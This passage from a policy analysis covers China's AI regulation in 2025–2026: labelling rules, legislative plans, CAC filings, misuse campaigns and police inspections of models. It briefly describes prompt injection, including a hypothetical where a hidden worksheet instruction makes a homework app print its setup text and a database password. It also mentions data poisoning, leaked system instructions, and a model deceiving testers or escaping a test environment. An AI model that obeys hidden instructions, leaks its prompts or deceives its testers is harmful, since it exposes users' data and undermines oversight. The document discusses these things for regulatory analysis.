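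The amendment's other changes have more force. IP Helpdesk, an EU-funded advice service, counts four new articles and thirteen changed or merged ones in *Regulating AI and Strengthening Legal Liability* (2025). The legislature raised the highest fixed fine, for breaches with especially serious consequences, from 1 million to 10 million yuan, and widened the law's reach over people and organisations abroad. These changes apply to AI companies because they run networks, as other internet businesses do. They also affect chatbots in particular, because the Interim Measures on generative AI rely on the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes. The maximum fine for a provider that lets prohibited content spread is now much larger than it was in 2023, but still only a fifth of the fixed maximum in the scholars' drafts.

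Some foreign accounts said the amendment contained far more. In an update to the June article, Werner wrote that the amendment included penalties for deepfakes, labelling rules and a ban on social scoring. None of these is in Article 20. The CAC and other agencies made the labelling rules separately.

### Labelling AI content, from September 2025

The most detailed new duties of 2025 came from the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content, which the CAC, the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued in March. The Measures took effect on 1 September, together with a national standard, GB 45438-2025, that sets out the technical details. This standard is mandatory, unlike the one the CAC uses for testing chatbots.

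The CAC had required labels on some deepfakes since January 2023. The new rules make that duty specific and extend it to the platforms where people post the content. They use explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit labels, which are data inside the file that software can read. The implicit label records that AI made the content, which provider's service produced it, and a reference number.

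| Who | What they have to do |
|---|---|
| Companies that offer AI generation | Put an explicit label on text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes that could mislead people; put an implicit label in the file; explain the labels in the user agreement |
| Platforms that spread content | Read the implicit label, add their own notice for viewers, and give users a way to declare AI content |
| App stores | Ask developers whether an app generates content with AI, and check its labelling documents |
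| Users | Declare AI content when they post it, and use the platform's labelling tool |
| Everyone | Not remove, alter, forge or hide labels with malicious intent, or supply tools for doing so |

Under the standard, a text label on an image must be at least 5% as high as the image's shorter side, so a picture 1,600 pixels wide and 1,000 high needs lettering at least 50 pixels tall. A label on a video must stay up for at least two seconds. Providers can label a sound recording with a spoken notice or a rhythm of tones that spells "AI" in Morse code.

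Suppose someone uses an app to generate a picture of a collapsed bridge and posts it on a social network. The app puts a visible notice in the corner of the picture and a code identifying the app in the file. The network's software detects the code and labels the picture as AI-generated. If the code is missing but the user says that AI made the picture, the network labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the user doesn't say so, but the software detects a visible label or other traces of generation, the network labels it as suspected AI content.

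The last step is the weakest. Anyone can remove both labels by taking a screenshot of a picture and cropping out the notice, and the network then has to rely on detection software that makes mistakes. Users can also ask a provider for a copy without the explicit label. The provider may agree once the user has accepted responsibility for labelling it, and must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. Someone who runs an open model on a home computer has no provider to add labels. That person must still declare the content when posting it, but compliance depends on their honesty.

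Officials kept adding to the system. Merits & Tree reported that in June 2025 the cybersecurity standards committee asked for comments on six practice guides, covering implicit labels for different file types, ways to protect those labels, and detection. The same month, the market regulator and the CAC proposed requiring live-stream sellers who use AI-generated presenters to tell viewers so throughout the broadcast.

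The labelling rules do well as follow-through. They bind named groups of companies and cover a file's whole route from the app to the viewer, with limited penalties that come from existing laws. But they are only loosely connected to the safety directives. The CAC published a draft in September 2024, two months after the Third Plenum called for oversight systems, but the duty to label is older than the plenum. Labels also address deception, by showing where a picture came from, and have no bearing on whether a model can help someone attack a power grid.

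### AI Plus and its targets

In the last week of August, days before the labelling rules took effect, the State Council published its opinions on the "Artificial Intelligence+" initiative, usually called AI Plus. CSET's translators describe it as a policy to speed up the adoption of AI across virtually every industry and part of society between 2025 and 2035, with particular emphasis on open-source models. In the Chinese text, the State Council names six priority areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance, and international cooperation.

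The State Council wanted more than 70% of China to be using "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications" by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035, China was to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society". The State Council did not explain how to calculate these rates, or whether they refer to people, companies or devices. In June 2025, 515 million people, about 37% of the population, used generative AI. If the 2027 target refers to people, that number would have to almost double in two and a half years. The State Council also wanted many of them to use agents, which can do more damage when they go wrong because they can act on a person's behalf.

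AI Plus is only guidance, but its targets have dates and percentages that superiors can use to judge a province or a ministry. The government had published nothing nearly as definite about an AI statute, and the legislative work had no drafter and no deadline.

The document also covers safety. The State Council asks for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, in the same order Xi used, and lists models that nobody can interpret, false output and algorithmic discrimination as risks. It repeats the May plan's phrase about advancing legislation for AI's healthy development and calls for improvements to safety assessment and filing. It sets no target for any of this, so a ministry could report in 2027 that AI had reached 70% of its sector without having to report how many of the systems had been tested.

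The delegates who proposed a law in March had argued that wide adoption was a reason for a statute, because more people would be exposed to harm and companies would want to know their liability. They said the industry urgently needed legal protection. During 2025 the government instead chose to set the pace of adoption first and supply rules for particular problems as they came up.

### The reasons officials and scholars gave

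Officials spoke of doing things in the right order and rarely said that they were postponing an AI law. The State Council's and the Standing Committee's plans for 2025 both contain a general rule for reforms: make a new law promptly where one is needed, amend laws that no longer fit, and authorise trials where conditions for legislation are "not yet ripe". Wang Hongyu of the Legislative Affairs Commission had recommended the same order for AI a year earlier. An expert quoted by Caixin Global after the Cybersecurity Law was amended made the case more directly, saying that adding AI clauses to existing laws was more practical because a comprehensive law was not ready.

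CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, took a similar position in its *互联网法治研究报告* (2025), a review of internet law published that December. It advised legislators to get the "rhythm and progress" of lawmaking right. But it called the EU's AI Act a benchmark that was entering its main phase of implementation, and it didn't treat comprehensive laws as a mistake.

In *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a Beihang University journal brought together eight legal scholars, including Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who led the two rival drafts. The introduction said that speeding up AI legislation had become the mainstream academic view, but that scholars still disagreed considerably about the law's purpose, structure and rules.

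Xu and Zhang (2024), in *人工智能立法*, list five faults in China's existing approach: unclear aims, an incomplete legislative structure, no clear regulator, rigid regulatory methods and gaps in jurisdiction. They propose a general law with specific rules beneath it and a clear minimum safety standard, partly so that officials don't stretch "security" to cover everything and harm the industry. They list these faults to argue for legislating well, though a cautious official could take them as reasons to wait.

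In March 2026, Xu Anbiao, a member of the NPC Standing Committee, told Global Times (2026) that AI legislation was a problem for the whole world, and that legislators had to balance regulating the technology with protecting its development.

These are good reasons not to rush a single law covering copyright, liability, employment and self-driving cars, but weaker reasons for having no statutory duty on frontier risk. Wang Hongyu's sequence allowed for short, narrow laws where a problem needed one, and the Cybersecurity Law was open for amendment for most of the autumn. Legislators could have added a second article requiring developers of the most capable models to test them for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents to a named agency, without first settling who owns AI-generated images.

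## The law returns to the agenda, 2026

Chinese officials spoke more and more firmly about a comprehensive AI law during 2026. In March they promised to research one. In May the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive" legislation, and by November the planning agency called it the foundation of China's AI rules. As of early December, no official body has published a draft, and no public document names anyone to write one.

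### More research, in March and April

On 9 March Zhao Leji, chairman of the NPC Standing Committee, presented its annual work report to the full congress. *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (Zhao, 2026) listed 32 laws that the legislature would make or revise, including a childcare law and a revised Water Law. AI was not on the list, but in a later sentence the committee promised to "strengthen legislative research" in AI and other sectors. It had promised much the same in March 2025, and after a year of research AI was still not on the list.

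Three days later the justice minister, He Rong, told reporters that China would accelerate research on legislation for AI and for the low-altitude economy. Xinhua's *Minister* (2026) notes that the justice ministry plans the government's legislative work, drafts laws or organises their drafting, and coordinates between agencies. It would therefore have to steer any State Council bill on AI. The minister promised that regulations on airspace management would come out that year, but for AI promised only faster research.

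In April Wang Hongyu, the legislative official who had argued in a 2024 speech for regulating AI in stages, published an article in *Studies on Intelligent Society*. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reported that the article built on the thinking in that speech and set some new priorities. The article is not a binding commitment, but its continuity with the speech suggests that a general law would still come last.

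### The two plans of 11 May

The State Council and the NPC Standing Committee both released their 2026 legislative plans on 11 May. The preface to the State Council's plan contains the year's strongest written commitment, that "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence will be accelerated", as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). The State Council also promises better legislation on important uses of AI and on what all AI depends on, including data, computing power, algorithms and secure supply chains.

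In 2025 the State Council had promised only to "advance" legislative work on AI, without saying what kind. The new wording also goes further than the five-year outline of March 2026, which officials could satisfy by amending existing laws, because a series of small amendments would hardly count as comprehensive. The legislation could still take the form of State Council regulations rather than a statute, since the Chinese word for legislation, *lifa*, covers both.

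In the plan's preface, the State Council promises to speed up work on an AI law, but none of the bills on the attached list is about AI. The list names 14 bills, with their drafters, that the State Council intends to submit to the legislature, and 28 more that it is preparing to submit. The 28 include the Radio and Television Law and the Pharmacists Law, which were listed on either side of the AI law in the 2023 plan.

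An AI bill could still appear at any time despite the omission, because the plan ends with a clause for unlisted projects. These include any that the Party's Central Committee assigns and any that the country urgently needs for national security or for "new productive forces", the leadership's term for growth based on advanced technology. The clause is broad enough to allow a law on almost any subject.

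The NPC Standing Committee's 2026 legislative plan kept "the healthy development of artificial intelligence" at the end of its preparatory tier, as in 2024 and 2025. The committee's chairman and vice-chairs approved the plan in principle in December 2025 and revised it on 20 April 2026, after the five-year outline came out, but left AI in last place.

The AI law is only a preparatory project in the legislature's plan. That status does not hold it back, because five of the 14 bills that the State Council intends to submit in 2026, including revisions of the Customs Law and the Lawyers Law, share it. Unlike the AI law, each of the five has a title and an agency responsible for the text.

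The plan also gives reason to treat a minister's forecast cautiously. He Rong had announced airspace regulations for 2026, but they are on the State Council's preparatory list, not among the 24 regulations the council expects to finish.

### How scholars close to the process read the promise

In July, Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026) asked two legal scholars when a comprehensive law would be appropriate. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences answered that China first makes rules for particular fields and will write a unified law once conditions are ripe. Zhi's three conditions are that legislators understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how existing rules and regulators are working.

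These are sensible things to know before writing a law, but there is no test for when legislators know enough about any of them. They may never know enough about the first, because AI keeps changing. Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years include clearer rules on training data and liability, and raising algorithm filing and safety assessment from departmental rules to a higher legal rank "when appropriate". That last change would remove some of the doubt about the CAC's powers, and legislators could make it without a comprehensive law.

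Dai Xin of Peking University, the other scholar, wanted legislators to concentrate on a framework for who decides each kind of question and by what procedure. This would address one of the existing system's main weaknesses, that nobody is clearly responsible for frontier risk. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) gives excerpts in English but merges the two scholars' answers, so Dai's emphasis on dividing responsibility is hard to see.

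Opinion had changed little by the autumn. Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), an October article in the newspaper of China's state prosecutors, opened with OpenAI's decision in August to slow the scaling of its models because of rising risks. It described an early consensus among scholars that China can't expect to pass a comprehensive law in one step, but should set rules before harm occurs. Following both ideas would require passing a narrower law first.

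### The planning agency takes up the subject

From July the most frequent promises came from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which drafts the five-year plans. On 7 July Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, set out five priorities for the AI industry at a press conference in Shanghai. The fifth was to keep AI "safe and controllable", and it included faster legislation, according to National Business Daily's *国家发展改革委披露人工智能产业“十五五”五大工作思路* (2026). The risks he named were misuse of data, deepfakes and leaks of private information, though he also said that humans must control AI.

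On 31 July, two weeks after Xi had called for AI laws in Shanghai, the NDRC's spokesperson, Jiang Yi, went further, naming the Artificial Intelligence Law and promising to speed up work on it. Securities Times' *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) and Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* both include the promise among Jiang's statements. ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) has it in the headline but not in its account of the remarks.

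Jiang's wording is the most definite of the year about the form of the law, because "Artificial Intelligence Law" can only mean a statute. Jiang spoke at an economic briefing, and also praised Chinese companies' open models and compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. According to ITHome, Jiang repeated the leadership's request for monitoring, early-warning and emergency-response systems, but did not say who would run them.

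### The promise of 3 November

Wang Ruomeng gave the fullest statement at an NDRC press conference on 3 November, and National Business Daily's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026) reported his answer at length. He said China would review its experience governing AI and speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation, which he called the "four beams and eight pillars" of the AI legal system, a common phrase for a main structure. In Chinese usage, a foundational law is one that other laws and rules build on. He did not repeat Jiang's phrase "Artificial Intelligence Law", but it is hard to see what else would fit his description.

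He gave no date. Xinhua's *深化拓展“人工智能+”行动 推动海洋经济高质量发展* (2026) shows that he was describing work for the 15th Five-Year Plan period, which runs to the end of 2030, so a law passed in 2029 would keep the promise.

The rest of the answer gives some idea of the law that the NDRC has in mind:

- safety standards and ethical norms for a system's whole life cycle, from research to use;
- regular reviews of how the rules are working, with changes where they no longer fit;
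- transition periods for new requirements, and advice to help companies comply;
- "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can test products under supervision with more freedom to make mistakes;
- agencies accepting the results of each other's checks;
- companies disclosing safety risks promptly and reporting incidents and vulnerabilities without waiting for officials to ask.

Much of this is meant to make compliance cheaper. Mutual recognition of checks would help companies that now answer to several agencies. It also suggests that the NDRC expects those agencies to stay, since a single AI regulator, like the one in the 2023 Model Law, would have less need for it. Regular reviews address the common objection that a statute would soon be out of date.

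Incident reporting matters most for frontier risk. If developers had to report that a model had deceived its testers or escaped a test environment, regulators could learn of a danger before it harmed anyone outside the company. But Wang said only that the government would "promote" (*tuidong*) such reporting. He did not say whether the law would require it, which incidents it would cover, or whether it would apply to models that companies use only internally.

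Some foreign coverage connected the planned standards to loss of control. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an aggregated story drawing on Bloomberg, repeats a description of them as among the most comprehensive efforts to deal with AI escaping human control. Wang's reported answer gives little support for this, since the harms he discussed were job losses, algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes, loss of privacy and emotional dependence on chatbots. Life-cycle standards could include tests for loss of control, which TC260's voluntary framework already treats as a risk, but he did not say they would.

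He came a little closer when he discussed international cooperation. CNR's *佳话现场丨“十五五”培育壮大新动能 政策发力点进一步明晰* (2026) quotes him as saying that no company, industry or country can solve AI safety alone, and that governments should work together on safety standards, warnings and responses to incidents. Those measures could apply to an ordinary software vulnerability as well as a severe cross-border incident.

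The NDRC would also depend on other agencies for the standards. Xin Guobin, an industry vice-minister, had announced in August that China already had nearly 200 key AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). The committees that write the main ones answer to the industry ministry, the CAC and the national standards body. More standards would change little unless some were mandatory.

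### Who might write the law

The NDRC may be prominent because it is preparing to draft the law, or at least to lead the agencies that do. Or it may simply be doing its job of explaining the five-year plan, which calls for better AI laws. The second explanation is enough to account for the statements, since Wang spoke at the first of a series of briefings on the plan and Jiang at a briefing on the economy.

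The State Council's 2026 plan names the agencies responsible for drafting bills and regulations on other subjects. The table counts how many each agency is assigned, alone or with others, in China IP Law Update's translation of the plan.

| Agency | Bills to submit in 2026 | Regulations to finish in 2026 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDRC | 3 | 3 | Revision of the Price Law |
| Ministry of Justice | 1 | 6 | Regulations on the security of supply chains |
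| Ministry of Public Security | 2 | 1 | Revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law |
| CAC | 0 | 1 | Revision of the rules on internet information services |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | 0 | 1 | The same revision, jointly |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | 0 | 0 | None |

The NDRC drafts laws regularly and is used to working across ministries. Unlike the CAC, it has no filing system to protect, so other agencies might accept it more readily. The Ministry of Justice is at least as likely a choice. It is working with the NDRC on the regulation for a unified national market, which also involves many agencies, and its head, He Rong, was the first minister to promise work on AI legislation in 2026. A similar joint arrangement for the AI law, with the CAC and the industry ministry supplying the technical parts, seems most likely, though this is a guess.

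The choice would probably affect the contents. In Hangzhou, home to Alibaba and DeepSeek, the city's own development and reform commission drafted a local ordinance on the AI industry, which the city published for comment in the summer. Huang (2026) reports in *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见* that the draft is the first in China to give open source its own chapter. The drafters propose limited liability for those who share open data, more room to train models on copyrighted work, and support for companies with a single employee. They also include graded safety assessments for open-source AI and monitoring of its effects on jobs.

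Hangzhou's draft was meant to promote an industry, so it is a poor guide to what the same kind of agency would write if the Party leadership asked for a safety law. But the NDRC's description of the national law also has detailed ideas for reducing companies' costs and much vaguer ones for addressing severe risks.

### The Zhejiang University draft

In October four institutes, including Zhejiang University's law school and its institute for digital law, released version 1.0 of another expert draft AI law. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) introduced it with three practical problems: whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, how far a provider is liable when a language model gives a wrong answer, and how someone whose face appears in an AI-made video can collect evidence and get a remedy.

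A statute could help with the first of these in a way the CAC's rules can't. Zeng Lin, a lawyer, told Procuratorate Daily that courts can use the Interim Measures on generative AI as evidence of how careful a provider should be. But the measures are only a departmental rule, so judges can't rely on them directly to decide who owns a work or whether someone infringed its copyright. China's copyright law has no article on training AI models.

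Scholars told Caixin that the draft also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and heavy burdens on small businesses. It therefore combines stronger rights for users with relief for the industry, much as the NDRC proposed a few weeks later. Having fewer procedures before launch would help a small company with a harmless app, but for the most capable models it could weaken the one point at which Chinese officials can already stop a product, unless legislators kept a separate check for severe risks.

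The draft has no official standing, and nothing suggests that the NDRC or the legislature commissioned it. It suggests that scholars think a future law is worth trying to influence. It is weaker evidence that a law is close, because academics were similarly active in 2023 and 2024, before the State Council dropped the bill from its plan.

### A treaty ratified, and still no bill

On 4 November, the day after Wang's press conference, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no national statute devoted to AI. Two days later, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), the NPC Standing Committee voted to ratify the international agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025.

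Wang had said on 3 November that 38 countries had joined as founding members and that China was working to get the organisation running, according to Xinhua. He wanted it to help countries align their AI strategies, rules and technical standards. China has moved from proposing the organisation to ratification in less than a year and a half, while the domestic law has been on and off the government's plans since 2023.

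Passing a domestic AI law would be harder than ratifying the agreement. Diplomats had already settled the agreement's text, and lawmakers only had to approve it. Founding an international organisation also creates no duties for Alibaba or DeepSeek and takes no powers from the CAC. A domestic law would have to impose some duties on companies and shift some powers between regulators, and ministries would argue over its articles. The ratification is good evidence that the leadership wants a say in global AI rules, but it is little guide to how soon China will bind its own developers.

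A fairer comparison is with the law against cross-border corruption and the revised Water Law, which lawmakers passed that day. Both had been due for a first reading in 2026, and the Central Committee had requested the corruption law by name in its 2024 decision. The legislature can finish a bill within a year once the bill has a text and clear political backing.

An AI law could move as quickly, but the Standing Committee can't begin until it receives a draft. Its leaders approved the 2026 legislative plan in principle on 24 December 2025. If they keep to the same calendar, they will decide within weeks whether the 2027 plan lists an AI bill, although the public may not see that plan until spring.

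## Rules, inspections and penalties in 2026

While the legislature waited for a draft law, officials supervised AI with the rules they already had. In 2026 the CAC added hundreds of services to its register and ran a national campaign against AI misuse. Police also inspected models that the CAC had accepted, and concluded that most companies had concentrated on preventing unacceptable output, which is also the main thing the CAC tests for before launch.

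### The register doubles in a year

By 31 October 2026 the CAC had filed 1,245 generative AI services, and its local offices had registered another 955 apps and features that call a filed model, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). In November 2025 the totals were 611 and 306, so filed services have doubled in about a year and registered ones have tripled. Registration, the lighter procedure, now accounts for 43% of the combined total, up from a third.

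In September and October the CAC filed 133 services, a little over two a day. If other provinces follow Guangzhou's procedure, each service went through two technical reviews. Officials can probably keep up that pace with a standard content test. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities takes specialists much longer, so the CAC would have to hire more of them or limit such tests to the strongest models. The work also falls unevenly on local offices. Beijing had 319 filed services by 24 September, according to Beijing Daily's *北京市新增22款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), about a quarter of the national total.

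Companies must display the model's name and its filing or registration number in their apps, which helps users and app stores spot products that skipped the procedure. The number doesn't guarantee that the service still behaves as it did when officials tested it.

### Companions, children and agents

The latest filings included three services that run on a user's phone and one that offers "human-like interaction", the CAC's term for chatbots that imitate a person's character and form an emotional bond with the user. The CAC had published draft rules for these services on 27 December 2025. Under the draft, a provider would have to:

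- tell users clearly that they are talking to a machine, and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use;
- watch for signs of emotional dependence, and have a human take over the conversation if a user talks explicitly of suicide;
- obtain a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor;
- carry out a safety assessment once the service has a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month.

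The draft's penalties resembled those in the Interim Measures on generative AI and went as far as suspending the service. In 2026, China went further than the draft by banning AI partners for minors, according to Concordia AI.

These rules address dependence on chatbots, a harm that the 2023 measures barely touched, since a chatbot can cause it without producing a banned sentence. They also show that the CAC can, without a statute, identify a specific product, write duties for the companies that sell it, and add a category to the register.

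AI agents are harder to handle this way because they are useful in almost every industry. The existing rules on generative AI cover companies that offer agents to the public, and the CAC counted agents among the products it acted against in 2026. Compliance with TC260's more detailed work on agents is still voluntary.

Wang Changqing of the China Internet Network Information Center, an official research body, counted around 20 AI-related regulations that officials had issued since June 2025, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). It is unclear how many of them bind companies. Wang's examples included guidelines from the education, commerce and health authorities on bringing AI into their own fields, which are largely meant to spread the technology. More than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by June 2026, 98 million more than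 six months earlier.

### The CAC's campaign against AI misuse

The CAC regularly runs internet clean-up campaigns called *Qinglang* ("clear and bright"). In April 2026 it began a two-phase campaign on AI. The figures below come from its July notice on the first phase and its 2 September notice on the second.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Services that had not filed or registered, weak safety filters, data poisoning, missing labels | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors |
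| Items removed | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts penalised | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |
| Websites, apps and other AI products | Over 14,000, including agents | Over 2,400 |
| Other | Over 1,300 AI goods and 9 open datasets taken down | None reported |

The CAC calls both sets of figures cumulative, but the second total for items is lower than the first, so it must have counted each phase separately. The two totals add up to more than 11.6 million items.

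The first phase was closer to supervision of AI itself. Officials enforced the duty to file and tried to stop data poisoning, in which someone plants material in a model's training data or sources to change its answers. The 14,000 products that officials acted against are more than six times the number of services on the register today. Many were probably small agents or apps, and the CAC did not say how many had failed to file, but the total suggests a large market outside the filing system.

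Local offices chose their own methods. Zhejiang had companies repeat their tests often and improve how their models judge meaning. Guangdong combined technical patrols with on-site supervision and summoned companies to warn them. The CAC also listed what individual developers had done. Zhipu built a system to catch users whose intentions change over a long conversation, DeepSeek added software to detect suspicious training samples, and MiniMax blocked attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software. These measures are useful, and MiniMax's addresses a serious risk, but the CAC published no test results showing how well any of them work.

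In the second phase the CAC turned to what people make with AI. Its notice gives seven types of case:

1. accounts that used AI to rewrite classic novels such as *Journey to the West* with absurd plots;
2. fake disaster scenes, invented news, and digital presenters who misled older people into buying things;
3. face and voice swaps that impersonated public figures;
4. violent, frightening or vulgar images;
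5. disturbing cartoons and other harmful material involving children;
6. software that runs fake accounts and posts comments on its own;
7. platforms whose agents had pornographic profiles or conversations.

The first six types concern people who ran accounts on social media or messaging apps. Only the last concerns companies that offer AI products. For these companies, the CAC mentioned warnings, fines, removal from app stores, and closure if they refused to correct the problem. It did not say how large the fines were and replaced parts of the companies' names with asterisks, so outsiders cannot check what happened to any of them.

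The notice presents the companies behind the largest chatbots as cooperative. According to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), the CAC said that ByteDance (Doubao), Tencent (Yuanbao), Alibaba (Qwen) and Baidu (Ernie Bot) had tightened their review of training material and output. The regional outlet 羊城派 gave a less flattering account in *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026), reporting that regulators had pressed the same four to examine themselves and get better at blocking content harmful to minors. Both accounts may be true, since regulators can privately persuade a big company to make changes and then publicly thank it for its help.

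In a separate campaign against online rumours, police investigated more than 170 cases of AI-fabricated rumours in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026). In August the Ministry of Public Security published 14 cases of rumours about businesses, mostly carmakers, and several involved AI. A man in Henan had used AI to make a video of a car crash that never happened. Another, in Jiangsu, had falsely claimed that a company's real video was AI-generated, so a case counted as AI-related may not involve any use of AI. Most people in the 14 cases received administrative penalties, and one might face criminal charges.

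### Police inspect models the CAC had accepted

On 6 December the ministry's cybersecurity bureau said that during 2026 it had organised local police to inspect AI models and services that had already completed filing or registration. The inspections covered information security (mainly content), network security and data security, and the bureau found the same weakness in all three. Most operators were still putting their protective resources into making "the model say fewer wrong things", as National Business Daily quoted the bureau, and lacked verifiable controls over what happens to the model's output and to data.

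Faisal (2026), in *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms*, gives more of the findings:

- More than 60% of the companies had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data.
- More than 200 services had not implemented graded protection, the Cybersecurity Law's tiered security scheme for computer networks.
- Some services were vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.
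- Some interfaces had no check on who was using them and no limit on how often.
- Some models leaked personal information, passwords or the hidden instructions their developers had given them.
- One leading developer, which the bureau did not name, had left the vetting and training of its data-labelling workers entirely to suppliers.

These findings are serious, but it is hard to tell how serious. The bureau did not disclose how many companies it inspected, so it is unclear how many the 60% represents. A "problem" could be a missing record or a large collection of stolen personal data. The figure for graded protection is a little more informative. If all 200 services were on the CAC's register, they made up at least 9% of it, and a larger share of those that police inspected. The bureau named no companies and announced no fines or suspensions.

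A service could pass the CAC's tests and still fail a police inspection. Suppose a tutoring business builds a homework app on a filed model and registers it with the provincial cyberspace office. A pupil uploads a worksheet in which someone has hidden an instruction to print the app's setup text. The app prints it, including the password to a database of pupils' names and addresses. The reply has no banned content, and the underlying model may have passed every test in the filing standard. The failure lies in how the business connected the model to its data.

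The first of the bureau's three recommendations was that companies should stop treating filing as proof of safety, because it is only an entry procedure. A business that builds on someone else's filed model is itself a service provider and has to complete its own registration and safety assessment.

The second was that companies should be able to prove that they follow their own rules. The bureau said the most common form of false compliance was buying security equipment and never using it, or announcing policies and never applying them. Inspectors will give a company no credit for a policy it cannot show it has carried out, and may treat the document as evidence of poor management.

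The third was to prevent problems earlier. Companies should detect and block high-risk requests, check the purpose of sensitive questions, and keep records for tracing data from its source to each use. They should also fix ordinary software flaws before launch and not use the novelty of AI to excuse old security failings.

This describes the weaknesses in Chinese AI supervision better than the CAC's campaign figures do, and it is also an indirect criticism of filing. Officials test what a chatbot says before launch but leave most of the checking of training data to companies, so companies sensibly spend their money on the chatbot's answers. If more than half of the inspected companies had data problems after filing, either the checks missed the problems or the companies let their standards slip once they had a filing number.

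### Two regulators with overlapping powers

The police based their inspections on the Measures for Supervision and Inspection of Cyberspace Security by Public Security Organs, Order No. 176 of the Ministry of Public Security. The order is a departmental rule, like most of the CAC's AI rules. Police use it to check whether network operators and companies that handle data or personal information have met their existing legal duties, which come mainly from the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

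None of these categories depends on offering AI to the public, so police could presumably inspect even a laboratory that keeps a powerful model for its own engineers. But they would check its passwords, logs and data records, and would need some other authority to make the laboratory test what the model can do. The 2026 inspections covered only filed and registered services.

The CAC decides which public services may launch, while the police run graded protection, investigate crimes and inspect companies that are already operating. Both agencies look at content, personal data and network security, so one company can face demands from both about the same system.

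Official guidance may conflict on what the rules require of a business that builds a public app on a filed model. The police say the business has to complete its own safety assessment, while Guangzhou's guide exempts it from submitting an assessment report when it registers. A business can follow both by doing the assessment and keeping the report, but one that followed only the guide could easily think it had done enough. With 955 apps and features registered, a single agreed answer would be useful, and an AI law could supply one.

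The police bureau called filing a *zhunru* procedure. Officials use that word for admission to a market, which supports Matt Sheehan's view that filing works like a licence. The term is also a franker description than the one in the published rules.

### The state security minister's priorities

In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in the CAC's magazine calling for China to quickly build a system for preventing and controlling AI risks. His ministry is the civilian intelligence service, separate from the Ministry of Public Security. Caixin reprinted the article's opening, in which Chen quotes Xi's instruction to improve the institutions that supervise AI.

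Chen puts political security first. He warns that hostile forces are using generative AI and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict cheaply and on a large scale, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He calls this "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security". He then says AI helps hackers find weaknesses in computer systems and write malicious software faster. He believes AI also affects other areas, including espionage, data protection, technological development, social governance and military affairs.

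The order follows the Party's general doctrine on national security, which treats political security as the foundation of everything else, so a minister of state security would probably begin there whatever the technology. Even so, it shows how broad a "risk control system" could be. Officials could build one that is very good at finding political rumours but would help little if a model escaped its developer's control. *China Daily*'s list of areas does not mention loss of control separately, though it could come under technological development or military affairs.

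Chen's second concern is closer to frontier risk. An AI that finds unknown flaws in software could help someone attack a bank or a power grid. An intelligence service has strong reasons to want early warning of that, and it is well placed to know what foreign models can do. But it would keep most of what it learned secret, including from the developers whose models posed the risk.

### Enforcement by type of harm

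| Type of harm | Published action in 2026 | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Political content and false news | Over 170 police cases of AI-made rumours in six months; fake news and disaster videos in the CAC's campaign | Administrative penalties in most of the 14 published rumour cases; action against accounts |
| Fraud and impersonation | Face and voice swaps; false advertising by digital presenters | Action against accounts, with no separate total |
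| Privacy and data | Training-data problems at over 60% of inspected companies; leaks of personal information | No penalties announced |
| Minors | Disturbing videos of or for children; agents with sexual content | Action against accounts; warnings, fines, removal or closure for products that were not corrected |
| Cybersecurity | Over 200 services without graded protection; prompt injection and exposed interfaces | No penalties announced |
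| Frontier risk | No published case | None |

The table shows that regulators have mostly penalised people who post AI content, while companies with weak data controls or poor security have received advice. Removing a video is quick and needs no knowledge of how a model works, but proving that a developer mishandled its training data takes engineers, access to records and probably a response to the company's legal objections. These numbers can't be used to rank the harms, because the CAC did not divide its 11.6 million items by subject, and one police investigation may take more work than removing a thousand posts.

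The published examples include almost no openly political speech, although it comes first in the filing standard and in Chen's article. This is probably because officials rely on companies to filter it before launch and on platforms to delete it, and regulators have little to gain from publicising examples of what they wanted to suppress. The table therefore probably understates how much effort goes into controlling political content.

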